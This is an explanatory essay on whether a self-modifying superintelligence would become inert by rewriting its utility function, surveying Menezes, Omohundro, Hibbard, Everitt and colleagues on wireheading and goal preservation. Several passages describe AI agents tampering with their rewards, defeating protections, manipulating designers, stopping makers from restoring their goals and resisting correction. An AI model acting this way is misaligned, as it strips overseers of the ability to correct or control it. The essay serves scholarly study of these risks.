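# Whether an advanced AI free of selection pressure would become inert or stagnate

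## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers often model an intelligent machine as an agent that tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. A machine capable of rewriting its own program could presumably rewrite that rule too. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (September 2016), Telmo Menezes argued that a superintelligence designed by humans would eventually replace its utility function with one that is always fully satisfied, and then do nothing. He argued that a superintelligence produced by evolution would remain active, because evolution would preserve its goal of persisting.

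Menezes, who worked at the Centre Marc Bloch in Berlin, concluded from this that, in the long run, intelligence of any kind is possible only inside evolutionary processes. He added the caveat that conscious beings might behave in ways no account based on utility can explain.

### Utility, maximising and discounting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Her utility function assigns 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to walking dry with her hands free. To maximise expected utility, she weights each number by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

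The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the same outcomes scored 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella at home would score higher, 4.4 to 4. If two acts tie, she may choose either under the theory.

Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure, but most decision theorists now use it to mean preference. A "satisfied" agent in this debate is therefore one whose score has reached its maximum, whether or not it feels content. Menezes deliberately leaves felt experience out of his argument.

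A utility is also supposed to be a real number, which infinity is not. This is a minor problem for Menezes, whose agent awards itself infinite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by keeping the utility of any one moment between 0 and 1, so a perfectly satisfied agent scores 1.

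An agent that acts over time also needs a way to add its moments together. Everitt and colleagues use discounting, which makes later utility count for less. They choose a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply by it once more for each step into the future:

total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later. An agent that received a utility of 1 at every step forever would total 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10, the most any agent could reach.

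### Superintelligence

Menezes uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else falls well short of that. The definition doesn't require winning at everything. Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent* that a superintelligence would play tic-tac-toe perfectly and still fail to beat a competent human, since a draw is the best possible result against good play. The argument about inertness depends on one particular ability, getting past any lock a human designer could put on the utility function.

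### Designed and evolved systems

A designed system has a utility function that its maker set explicitly. Menezes gives the example of chess and Go programs, where a programmer decides what counts as a win and the program looks for moves that lead to it. Nobody set a goal for evolved systems such as human beings. Hunger, pain, loneliness and boredom guide what people do, and according to Menezes, people have these drives because variants that did not lead to survival and reproduction died out. He describes the result as an implicit utility function for persistence, meaning the persistence of the kind of organism, not of each individual.

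Some systems don't fit clearly into either category. In genetic programming, computer programs vary and compete over many generations, so in one sense they "aim" at lasting. But a person builds the environment so that a program lasts only by solving a problem that person cares about. Menezes concedes that this case is less clear.

Evolution here means evolution by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual three conditions for it in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out:

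- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect (inheritance).

Darwin's wolves meet all three conditions. Some wolves have longer legs than others, the long-legged ones catch more prey and raise more young, and their young tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

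Philosophers have found problem cases for these conditions. A variant that leaves no more offspring than its rivals, but breeds twice as fast, will still take over. Other populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection favours a stable mixture. Darwin used his theory to explain plants that keep two or three forms of flower indefinitely. "Selection pressure" is a condition under which some variants last or multiply more than others because of their traits. As these cases show, it does not guarantee change, let alone improvement.

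Training a neural network is a different kind of adaptation. The network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest and makes that change. Ordinarily, this process adjusts a single network, which leaves no offspring. The network improves by following a calculated direction, whereas a species improves because some chance variants do better than others. Menezes therefore classes such training as adaptation without evolution, which can produce very complex structures but lacks the underlying goal of persistence.

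Selection and learning can also act on the same system. Natural selection shapes the starting structure of brains over generations, and learning alters each brain during its lifetime. The experiments in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) imitate this in artificial networks, using a genetic algorithm for selection and gradient descent for learning, as separate steps.

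Natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically closer than these descriptions suggest. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as special cases of one equation. In it, change comes from a push towards better performance, rescaled to fit the shape of the space of possibilities, with added terms for bias and noise. The two processes still differ in that natural selection shifts the frequencies of variants in a population, while many learning algorithms update one set of parameters. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by randomly mutating its weights, with a condition on which mutations are kept, becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise as the mutations get smaller. *Direct From Darwin* (2026)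 goes further and treats the strict association of evolution with gradient-free methods as an accident of one computing tradition.

These results describe how a search proceeds. They don't establish where the standard of success comes from, and the contrast between designed and evolved systems depends on that. In the equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues proved, both procedures work on a loss function, which a person can write for either one. So a shared equation is not enough to give a trained network the goal of lasting.

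Other papers define selection differently. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes training as selection from a network's random initial weights, but selection that cannot generate fresh variation on top of what it has built. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, places gradient descent in a broad class of selection processes that includes evolution by natural selection but does not require populations or reproduction. He acknowledges the objection that the variation is not purely random, because the gradient steers it, and likens the case to selective breeding.

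### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Menezes writes that once his agent has found the satisfied utility function, it makes no further progress on its original problem and becomes inert. That sentence combines at least two distinct outcomes, and discussions of the subject add two more.

An example from Everitt and colleagues helps distinguish them. A generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its utility function is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces this function with the constant 1, so that every possible future has the maximum utility. Suppose the agent types it.

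The agent might then become "inert", meaning that it makes no more chess moves and takes no other purposeful action.

Or the agent might be indifferent. All its options now score the same, so its utility function gives it no reason to choose one over another. It could go on playing good chess, play terrible chess, or sit still. Everitt and colleagues mention a relatively benign failure of this sort, in which the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down. An indifferent agent that happens to sit still would look just like an inert one from the outside, but nothing in its goal would keep it still.

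A survival agent, by contrast, gives up chess but does not become inert. Its goal is trivially met, and it acts only to keep existing in that state, which may include stopping its makers from restoring the old utility function. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the worst case and compare it to computer viruses, which they call very simple survival agents that can already be hard to stop.

The remaining outcome is stagnation, in which the agent stays active but gains no further ability, knowledge or reach. A chess program that has stopped learning is already in this state, without any change to its utility function, and might play a million more games at the same strength. A survival agent could also stagnate if its present abilities were enough to keep it safe, but it might equally have to keep improving to stay ahead of a threat. Evidence that a system has stopped improving is therefore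 weak evidence that it will stop acting.

### Changing the goal and tampering with the reward

The chess agent's command is a case of utility self-modification, in which the agent changes its own utility function. In the related case of "wireheading", as Everitt and colleagues use the term, the agent leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the reward or evidence that reaches it.

Suppose the chess agent had altered its reward sensor so that it always reported 1. Its utility function would still be "the latest reward", and only the input would be false. A companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), models this with a "self-delusion function", which maps the true reward to the reward the agent observes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a small example in which an agent moves around a grid and one tile lets it change its own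 sensors. Every later reward then reads as roughly 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program can safely handle and far more than the agent could earn by the rules.

A wireheaded agent still ranks futures in which its sensor keeps reporting the maximum above other futures, whereas an agent whose utility function returns 1 for everything ranks no future above any other. A proof about one kind of tampering also may not apply to the other. Everitt and colleagues say that their results on self-modification do not rule out an agent that rigs the chessboard program to give rewards for games it has not won.

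The meaning of "wireheading" varies considerably between papers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the term to an agent that tampers with the source code of the program computing its reward, or with that program's output. This comes close to self-modification if the program is inside the agent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word for interference with how a reward is computed or observed, and treats it as one form of reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a reward without doing the intended task. A robot gripper that moves between the camera and an object, so that it only appears to hold the object, is ordinary reward hacking. A report that a system has "wireheaded" may therefore describe any of several behaviors, most of which don't change the system's utility function.

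### Where the positions part

Menezes thinks a designed superintelligence that could change its goal would do so, given time. Everitt and colleagues start from an opposing argument, usually called goal preservation, that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008. He argued that an agent has reason to keep its present goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self pursues it too.

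If the agent gave itself a goal that would be satisfied whatever happened, it might stop acting. It might also keep acting without preferring any outcome, or work hard to stay in existence.

The claim concerns an advanced AI that is under no evolutionary pressure to keep persistence as a goal. A real system might not fit that description if people, markets or rival machines would keep some AI systems and discard others, and if this counts as selection.

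## The argument that a designed superintelligence ends up doing nothing

Menezes was responding to two common fears about superintelligence. One is that a machine would pursue the goal people gave it with disastrous side effects. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", whose only goal is to make paperclips and which works out how to turn the whole solar system into them. In an older version, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine built to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous math problem, turns the solar system into a computer to do it. The other is that a machine would put its own survival above everything else. Menezes thinks a designed machine would eventually become too intelligent for either fear to apply.

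### The steps of the argument

Menezes does not number his steps. Written out in full, with one assumption that he leaves unstated, they run as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to maximise some utility function.
2. In a designed agent, either the utility function or the means of consulting it is part of the agent's own program.
3. A superintelligence can defeat any protection that a human designer builds.
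4. Given enough time, changing its utility function therefore becomes one of the actions open to the agent.
5. A function that always returns the highest possible value gives a better score than any real achievement could.
6. The agent picks the action that leaves it with the highest score, even if that action changes how it computes scores.
7. The agent therefore adopts the constant function. Nothing it does afterwards can raise its score, so it stops.

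The unstated assumption is that the agent goes by the score it will end up with. Menezes builds this into his worked example.

### The sliding-blocks puzzle

The example is a 3 × 3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to get the tiles in order, left to right and top to bottom. Menezes gives the program the following utility function, where S is the state of the grid and n is the number of steps so far:

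u(S) = 100 − n, if S is in order
u(S) = −n, otherwise

Each step costs a point, which discourages the program from making unnecessary moves.

Suppose the top two rows are already in order and the bottom row reads gap, 7, 8. The program builds a search tree, listing every possible first move, then every move that could follow each of those, and so on. It can start by sliding the 7 left or the 4 down. Either move leaves the grid out of order and scores −1. Sliding the 7 left and then the 8 left completes the grid and scores 100 − 2 = 98. Every other pair of moves scores −2. The next shortest solution takes four moves and scores 96, so the program slides the 7 and then the 8.

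Menezes then adds a branch to the tree, an action that replaces the utility function with

u′(S) = ∞

This function, u′, doesn't depend on the grid or the number of steps. The new branch scores infinity and the branch that solves the grid scores 98, so a program that takes the highest-scoring branch will rewrite its function and leave the tiles where they are, even if the rewrite were to take a thousand steps.

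Menezes doesn't specify how the program would do this. In the simplest case, it edits its own code. It might also manipulate a person into making the change, or use some method that no human could think of.

The infinite score in this tree comes from the new function. The old function would score the same branch −1 after one step, since the grid is still out of order. The main reply to Menezes is that the agent would use the old function to decide.

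### Why there is always a better score to be had

Menezes extends the result from the puzzle to every intelligent system with a utility function. He argues that useful work always involves some constraint, because without one nobody would need the AI. In the puzzle the constraint is the number of steps, and elsewhere it might be energy or time. He concludes that only a utility function with a "bounded codomain", meaning that the values it may return stay within limits, can motivate useful work. The puzzle function, for example, never returns more than 100. Setting the function to a constant infinity beats any score within those limits, so Menezes calls this "ultimately – and always – the optimal move".

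This claim about bounded functions is too strong. The puzzle function has a highest value but no lowest one, since −n keeps falling as long as the program keeps making moves. A paperclip maximizer's utility function, the number of paperclips, has no highest value, and it would motivate a vast amount of work. But Menezes doesn't need the claim, because any number of paperclips the machine makes is finite, and infinity is larger.

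The argument is harder to make without infinite utility. If utility can only run from 0 to 1, as it does for the agents that Everitt and colleagues study, the best constant function returns 1, which beats an imperfect record at chess but only ties with a perfect one. If utility has no upper limit but the machine can only store finite numbers, it can always write down a larger one. Two years before Menezes, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that a machine that pursues reward too aggressively might set out to convert all the matter in the universe into memory, so as to hold an ever larger number. Such a machine would not be inert. Menezes avoids this outcome by letting his agent write "infinity", which leaves it no larger number to pursue.

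### What is true by definition and what Menezes argues for

Two of the premises are definitions. One, which Menezes takes from the AI researcher Shane Legg, defines intelligence as maximising a utility function. No experiment could refute a definition, but the argument covers only the systems that fit it. A machine might outperform people in virtually every field, and so be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, without maximising any utility function. Menezes's argument would not apply to that machine.

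His caveat about consciousness concerns this premise. He points out that no testable scientific theory explains why people have experiences, and he lists several competing views, including that consciousness is an illusion, that it emerges from matter, and that everything has it. He writes that only some of these views leave room for conscious beings whose behaviour utility maximisation cannot explain. He doesn't say which ones, or what such a being would do. The caveat leaves open the possibility that a conscious designed superintelligence would stay active, but gives no reason to expect it.

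The other definitional premise is that a superintelligence can defeat any human-made protection. A machine that met Bostrom's definition would presumably be much better than any person at defeating such protections, but it might still be unable to defeat all of them.

Other researchers reach a similar view without relying on a definition, so future evidence could support or undermine their predictions. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding or hardwiring the reward function is likely to work for early systems and those below human level. He expects it to backfire with a superintelligence, which would probably break the security measures or get at the function through a third party. If it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. Everitt and colleagues also think it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding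 ways to modify themselves, and they recommend building agents that don't want to.

Menezes does argue for the premise about where the utility function is located. Programmers usually treat it as a feature of the environment, which the agent can consult but not control. But to consult it, the agent needs some means of access, which has to be part of the agent's own program. This is plausible, but the puzzle example requires more. An agent that controls only its means of access could wirehead, but in the example the agent replaces the function itself.

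Menezes does not argue separately for the assumption that the agent is guided by its final score, but Yampolskiy does. He suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, whatever its particular goal is. It could then swap a hard goal for an easy one and regard itself as doing better. Yampolskiy presents this only as a remaining possibility, after acknowledging that most researchers in the field expect advanced agents to protect their goals.

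The last step, from a constant function to inertness, gets one sentence from Menezes and no supporting argument.

### The protection limit

Menezes sorts intelligent systems by how they arose and whether they are more or less capable than humans. The examples on the left are his and date from 2016.

| | Below human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | Symbolic systems, game-tree search, neural networks and reinforcement learning, none of them able to change its own utility function | Eventually makes its utility function a constant infinity and becomes inert |
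| **Evolved** | Genetic programming, whose programs have never escaped the environments people built for them | Puts its own persistence above everything else and displaces humans as the most intelligent species |

Menezes then marks two points on a scale of intelligence for designed systems. The lower is human level. The higher, the "protection limit", is the intelligence needed to defeat the best protection humans can build around a utility function. Between these points, a machine is more capable than its makers but still bound to the goal they gave it. Menezes thinks the familiar dangers, including the paperclip maximizer, apply in this range. Beyond the protection limit, he expects a designed machine to become inactive.

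The scale allows for machines that are smarter than humans but still cannot get past the lock, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a superintelligence can, by definition, defeat any protection. Menezes could reply that these machines are not yet superintelligent, since Bostrom's definition requires them to greatly exceed humans. But then the premise means only that a machine intelligent enough to break the lock can break it. Whether anyone will ever build such a machine and how far above human level the limit lies are empirical questions.

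Menezes concludes from the scale that better protection of the utility function makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous. While the protection holds, the machine might start an evolutionary process. It would then move from the designed row of the table to the evolved one and acquire a drive to persist. The harder it is for the machine to change its utility function, the more likely evolution is to start first. Menezes says there seems to be no way to estimate the absolute probability of this.

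Suppose, for illustration, that each year the machine has a 9% chance of breaking the lock and a 1% chance of starting an evolutionary process, and that whichever happens first settles its future. The chance that evolution, the dangerous outcome, comes first is then about 1 in 10. If a better lock cuts the yearly chance of breaking it to 1%, the chance that evolution comes first rises to 1 in 2.

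This works only if the better lock leaves the chance of evolution unchanged. A lock that also kept the machine from copying itself or running large experiments might lower both chances. If both fell by the same proportion, evolution would still come first 1 time in 10, and either event would take much longer to happen. Menezes doesn't discuss this possibility or explain why a machine still working towards its original goal would start an evolutionary process. It might do so to solve problems, as programmers do with genetic programming.

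On this scale, better protection also appears to have a more direct drawback, because raising the limit widens the range of intelligence in which a machine can outwit people while still pursuing a badly chosen goal. If Menezes is right about everything else, a designer who fears the paperclip maximizer should want the machine to reach its utility function quickly.

He therefore considers mechanisms against self-modification "ultimately futile", including attempts to write human ethics into the utility function, since the machine could replace the ethical function along with the rest. To reduce existential risk, he recommends research on consciousness and the complex dynamics of evolutionary systems. Consciousness is the one exception he allows to his argument, and evolved superintelligence is the danger he expects to last. He also holds that nobody could control a superhuman intelligence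 that was part of an evolutionary process, so research on evolution would presumably have to help people avoid starting such a process rather than manage one.

### Earlier and parallel versions

The worry that an intelligent being might short-circuit its own motivation is much older than Menezes's paper. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021) traces much of its modern form to experiments that the psychologist James Olds began in 1953. Olds put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. He and Peter Milner reported rates of 1,920 presses an hour. Yampolskiy writes that the rats lost all interest in food and died early. According to The Next Web, no rats died in the original experiments, although a 1971 study appeared to show animals starving themselves for the stimulation.

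By 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had applied the idea to whole civilisations. He speculated that advanced societies might withdraw into virtual pleasures, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. The biologist Gunther Stent made a similar suggestion at a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials. In these stories, as in Menezes's, a capable being gives up on the outside world. But a rat that presses a lever every two seconds has dropped its other activities for one it repeats endlessly, so it is not inert.

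A closer precedent is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It could change its own heuristics and goals to make discoveries in different fields. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive new discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. In another case, one of Eurisko's rules earned a very high rating by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

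Eurisko shows that a program which edits its own standards can end up with a standard that rewards inactivity. It was far from superintelligent, and Lenat's account doesn't establish that it changed its standards because it foresaw an easy score. Lenat solved the problem by moving the reward function's code out of the part that Eurisko could modify. Menezes expects this kind of protection to fail against a superintelligence.

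Yampolskiy's 2014 paper contains much of Menezes's argument. Yampolskiy reports that some people believe any system able to understand and change itself would stop doing anything useful, because it could produce "counterfeit utility" directly. Nobody would then have a reason to pay for building such machines. In one of his examples, a machine changes its goal to reward simple actions, or states of the world that would come about anyway. In another, a machine raises its reward for each action from 1 point to 10, then 100, then 1,000,000, until it spends all its time adjusting the numbers.

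Yampolskiy also connects wireheading to evolution. If many intelligent machines competed for limited resources, those that wireheaded would "stagnate and fail to compete", while the others went on improving. He expects this competition to protect machines up to about human level. He thinks a superintelligence is more likely to become a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to threaten it, and would then lack the evolutionary pressure to avoid wireheading. Menezes distinguishes designed from evolved machines by where their goals came from, whereas Yampolskiy's distinction depends on whether a machine has competitors now. On Yampolskiy's account, a designed machine among rivals could face the pressure that Menezes attributes only to evolved ones.

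Yampolskiy also describes how a machine might lose its goal by accident. Suppose it correctly judges the consequences of changing its reward function 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a hundred such decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yampolskiy argues that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would therefore lose its goal as soon as someone switched it on. But this assumes that every decision is about self-modification, and a careful machine might make very few decisions of that kind. Most mistakes would also presumably leave it with another demanding goal rather than one that is always satisfied.

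The best-known version of the idea is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI will bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the laid-back hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018) passed the tweet on in April 2018 in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, presents the theorem as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the paperclip maximizer, which would find it easier to stop caring about paperclips than to turn the universe into them.

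The theorem comes with no proof, and its claim is narrower than Menezes's. In the sliding-blocks puzzle, solving the grid takes two moves. If rewriting the utility function took a thousand, Bach's rule would give the program no reason to skip the puzzle, because the rule compares the effort of the two tasks. Menezes's program would still choose the rewrite, because it compares their scores. Kottke's post also quotes a passage from Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* that is closer to Bach's version. In the novel, a clever machine first considers whether it would be easier to get out of a task, while a dim one does as it is told. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

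In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger treat the possibility more broadly, under the name "AI halting". They include reward hacking among the causes and argue that the risk accumulates each time an AI rewrites itself. An AI that hacked its reward might end all external activity, or it might build ever larger blocks of memory to hold a higher score. They also describe causes unrelated to reward. An AI might finish its task, find that its goals contradict each other, or conclude that its goals are arbitrary because no observation can prove a goal correct. It might also decide that an infinite universe contains the same total utility whatever it does.

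They also cite Alan Turing's halting problem and take it to mean that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing proved only that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. People can still prove that particular programs will or won't halt, so his result doesn't settle whether Menezes's prediction is right.

Menezes thinks a designed superintelligence will eventually become inactive, and that an inert machine is no longer a threat. Turchin and Denkenberger disagree on both points. They write that halting at a late stage "seems to be a low-probability event", though they offer no calculation, and they count it among the possible global catastrophes. By that stage the AI might be running critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs, all of which would stop working when it did. Its robots might keep going without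 central supervision and evolve dangerous behaviour.

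## The reply that an agent judges a new goal by its present one

Menezes's agent judges a new goal by the score it will end up with, whichever function produces that score. The main reply is that a competent agent would judge a new goal by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximizer considered giving itself a constant utility function, it would predict that very few paperclips would exist afterwards and reject the idea.

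### Goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI would judge a new goal by its present one. An AI that can edit its own software can make changes that help it from then on, such as adopting a faster algorithm. A change to its goal would last just as long, but its future self would then be working towards something else. Omohundro called a mistaken change of this kind a catastrophe from the system's present point of view. He expected a capable system to study itself closely before editing anything.

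In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then work against everything it had wanted. His general rule is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility". He applies the rule to any system that picks actions to achieve a goal, whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

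In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". He limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Other goals can still change, as when a chess player drops a plan of attack for one more likely to win. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the final goal matters even more than survival. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy shuts down if the other copies still pursue its goal.

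Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a paperclip maximizer would not stop pursuing paperclips merely because it became more intelligent.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the logic with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and keeping the old goal will probably produce more.

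This reply assumes that the agent knows what its goal is. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this is often because they don't know precisely what those values are. A machine could be in the same position. Omohundro accepts that designers may at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, but he expects the system to work them out and write them down clearly so that its later versions will serve them. A system that hadn't yet done this might change its goal without noticing.

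### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into mathematics. His agent runs a program that looks at everything that has happened so far and picks two things: the next action, and the program that will run after it. Keeping the same program is one of the options. The agent picks the pair with the highest value, where

value of a program = utility now + γ × expected value of the program that runs next

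Here γ is the discount factor, and the agent's present utility function supplies the utility at every step, including the steps after a switch.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that such an agent never switches. If switching to a rival program at some point had a strictly higher value than staying, the rival would have to do strictly better than the original after some later observation, because both options use the same utility function. But the original program, by definition, picks the best available pair at every point, and the rival's choice is one of those pairs, so the rival can't do better.

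Hibbard states three assumptions for the proof: the discount factor stays constant, the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. He defends the last by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. He compares his result to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

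Menezes would object to the formula's assumption that the agent scores everything by its present utility function. Hibbard shows that an agent that decides this way will keep its goal, but he doesn't show that every intelligent machine must decide this way. He also warns that his result doesn't guarantee that a physical machine will keep its goal, since it could make a mistake or fail to stop another agent from corrupting it.

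### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues compare agents that score the future in different ways. On each turn, the agent in their model acts on the world and chooses its next utility function, with no limit on what it can choose. No real machine has this much freedom, but the exaggeration strengthens their main result, because if an agent that can change anything about itself keeps its goal, an agent with fewer opportunities to change should keep its goal too.

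They define three kinds of agent. Each adds up expected utilities over future steps and multiplies by γ once more for each step of delay. They differ in which utility function they use and in which policy they expect to follow, a policy being the rule that picks an action given what has happened so far. If k counts the steps into the future, the three totals are:

- Hedonistic: the sum of γᵏ × (utility at step k, by the function the agent will have then).
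- Ignorant: the sum of γᵏ × (utility at step k, by its present function, if its present policy picks every action).
- Realistic: the sum of γᵏ × (utility at step k, by its present function, if the policy it will really have by then picks the action).

The chess agent that can replace its utility function with the constant 1 shows the difference. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that honest play earns 0.6 a turn on average. Suppose also that after the rewrite the agent would play carelessly, since every move would satisfy it equally, and would earn only 0.1 a turn. At this discount factor, a steady amount per turn is worth ten times that amount in total. Counting from the turn after the choice, the agents would compare these totals:

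| Agent | Keep the goal and play honestly | Replace the goal with "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score every turn, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now whatever it types, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent foresees the careless play and scores it by its present reward function. It would type the command only if play afterwards earned more than 0.6 a turn. A different discount factor would change the totals but not their order, because it would scale them all equally.

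Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, they prove that no policy has a higher value than installing the constant function 1 on every turn (Theorem 14). This is close to the step Menezes takes in his puzzle, and it doesn't require infinite utility.

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever self-modification it chooses, so it may change itself at any time, in any way. The danger is accidental damage. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and harms its computer has changed its future policy, and an ignorant rover wouldn't count that as a loss.

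Theorem 16 is the formal version of goal preservation. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are also optimal by that function. The proof goes forward one turn at a time. An agent that is choosing optimally now will not adopt a policy that would later choose a worse action, because that would lower the expected utility it is now calculating. This holds even if the new policy would choose badly after only one unlikely observation, since the agent gives every possible observation some probability.

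This improves on Hibbard's result, which required the agent to leave itself unchanged when two options tied. A realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents, which could leave themselves unchanged forever but have no reason to.

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on the modifications, so the environment can't react to a change in the agent's code and the goal contains no special penalty for self-modification. The result covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly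 tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original function, since they are defined as maximising it. The paper's main contribution is therefore to identify the conditions for goal preservation, which are that an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present function.

Meeting these conditions has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goal to change as it learned more about what people want, it may change itself so that it stops learning this. It may also remove its habit of exploring, because trying actions that look second best, even to learn more about the world, usually lowers the total it expects. An agent that stopped exploring could stagnate without becoming inert. It would keep working towards its original goal, perhaps with a mistaken picture of the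 world that it no longer tested.

### The sliding-blocks puzzle rescored

The same distinction applies to Menezes's puzzle, where a solved grid earns 100 and every step costs a point. Suppose that rewriting the function takes one step. The program then has these branches to compare:

| Branch | Hedonistic score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the 7, then the 8 | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrite the function and leave the tiles alone | ∞ | −1 |
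| Rewrite the function, then solve the grid anyway | ∞ | 97 |

A realistic program would solve the puzzle rather than rewrite its function. The rewrite would waste a step even if the program then ordered the tiles, and its new function would give it no reason to order them. If it moved tiles at random after the rewrite, it would have a 1 in 6 chance of solving the grid in two moves, and its expected score after three steps would be about 14. The program that Menezes describes would accept even a thousand-step rewrite. A realistic program would score such a rewrite, followed by a perfect solution, at 100 − 1,002 = −902.

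Menezes's step therefore needs hedonistic scoring, which depends on how the program is written. A tree search scores a possible future by running a utility function on it. The branch in which the program rewrites its utility function scores infinity only if the program simulates its own altered memory and then runs the function stored there. A programmer could write a search that did this, but intelligence doesn't require it.

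Menezes defines intelligence as the ability to maximise "some" utility function. This separates intelligent things from stones only if the function is hard to satisfy, because even a stone maximises a function that returns infinity whatever happens. Menezes might appeal to the definition because the rewritten program does maximise a function, but that function is no longer hard to satisfy.

His prediction could still come true for badly designed machines. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build either hedonistic or ignorant agents. They associate the hedonistic kind with designers who use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and build an agent to optimise its utility at each moment.

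### Whether protection is futile

Menezes argued that a superintelligence could defeat any lock on its utility function. Omohundro similarly says that if changing itself would serve a machine's goals, it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If designers denied it access to its own code, or gave it a kind of revulsion at the thought of changing itself, it could build other agents to do the computations it couldn't do, or add a layer of software on top of the forbidden code and edit that layer.

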